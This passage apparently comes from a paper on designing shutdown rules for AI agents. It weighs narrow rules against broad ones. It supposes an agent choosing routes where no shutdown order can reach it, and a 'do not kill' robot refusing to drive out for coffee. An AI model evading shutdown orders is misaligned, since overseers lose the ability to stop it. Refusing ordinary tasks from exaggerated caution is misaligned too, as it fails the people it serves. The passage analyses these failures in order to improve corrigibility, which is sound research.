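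The most promising repair is to define violations narrowly. Benavoli and colleagues accept that a robot with "do not kill" as its top value might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could kill somebody. They think "shut down when told" is easier, since the order is clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. If the rule covers only how the agent responds to an order it has received, booking a hotel doesn't violate it. Most options then tie exactly on this rule, so the agent chooses between them based on the task. Nayebi's deference value is similarly narrow.

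But a rule about orders the agent has received gives it no reason to make sure it receives them. Like the faulty system in Carey's example, the agent could choose a route on which no order can reach it. Forbidding only deliberate interference would leave room for loopholes and accidents. Telling the agent to keep the chance of missing an order as low as possible would cover those too, but the assistant would then again be choosing between hotels based on differences of trillionths in that chance.
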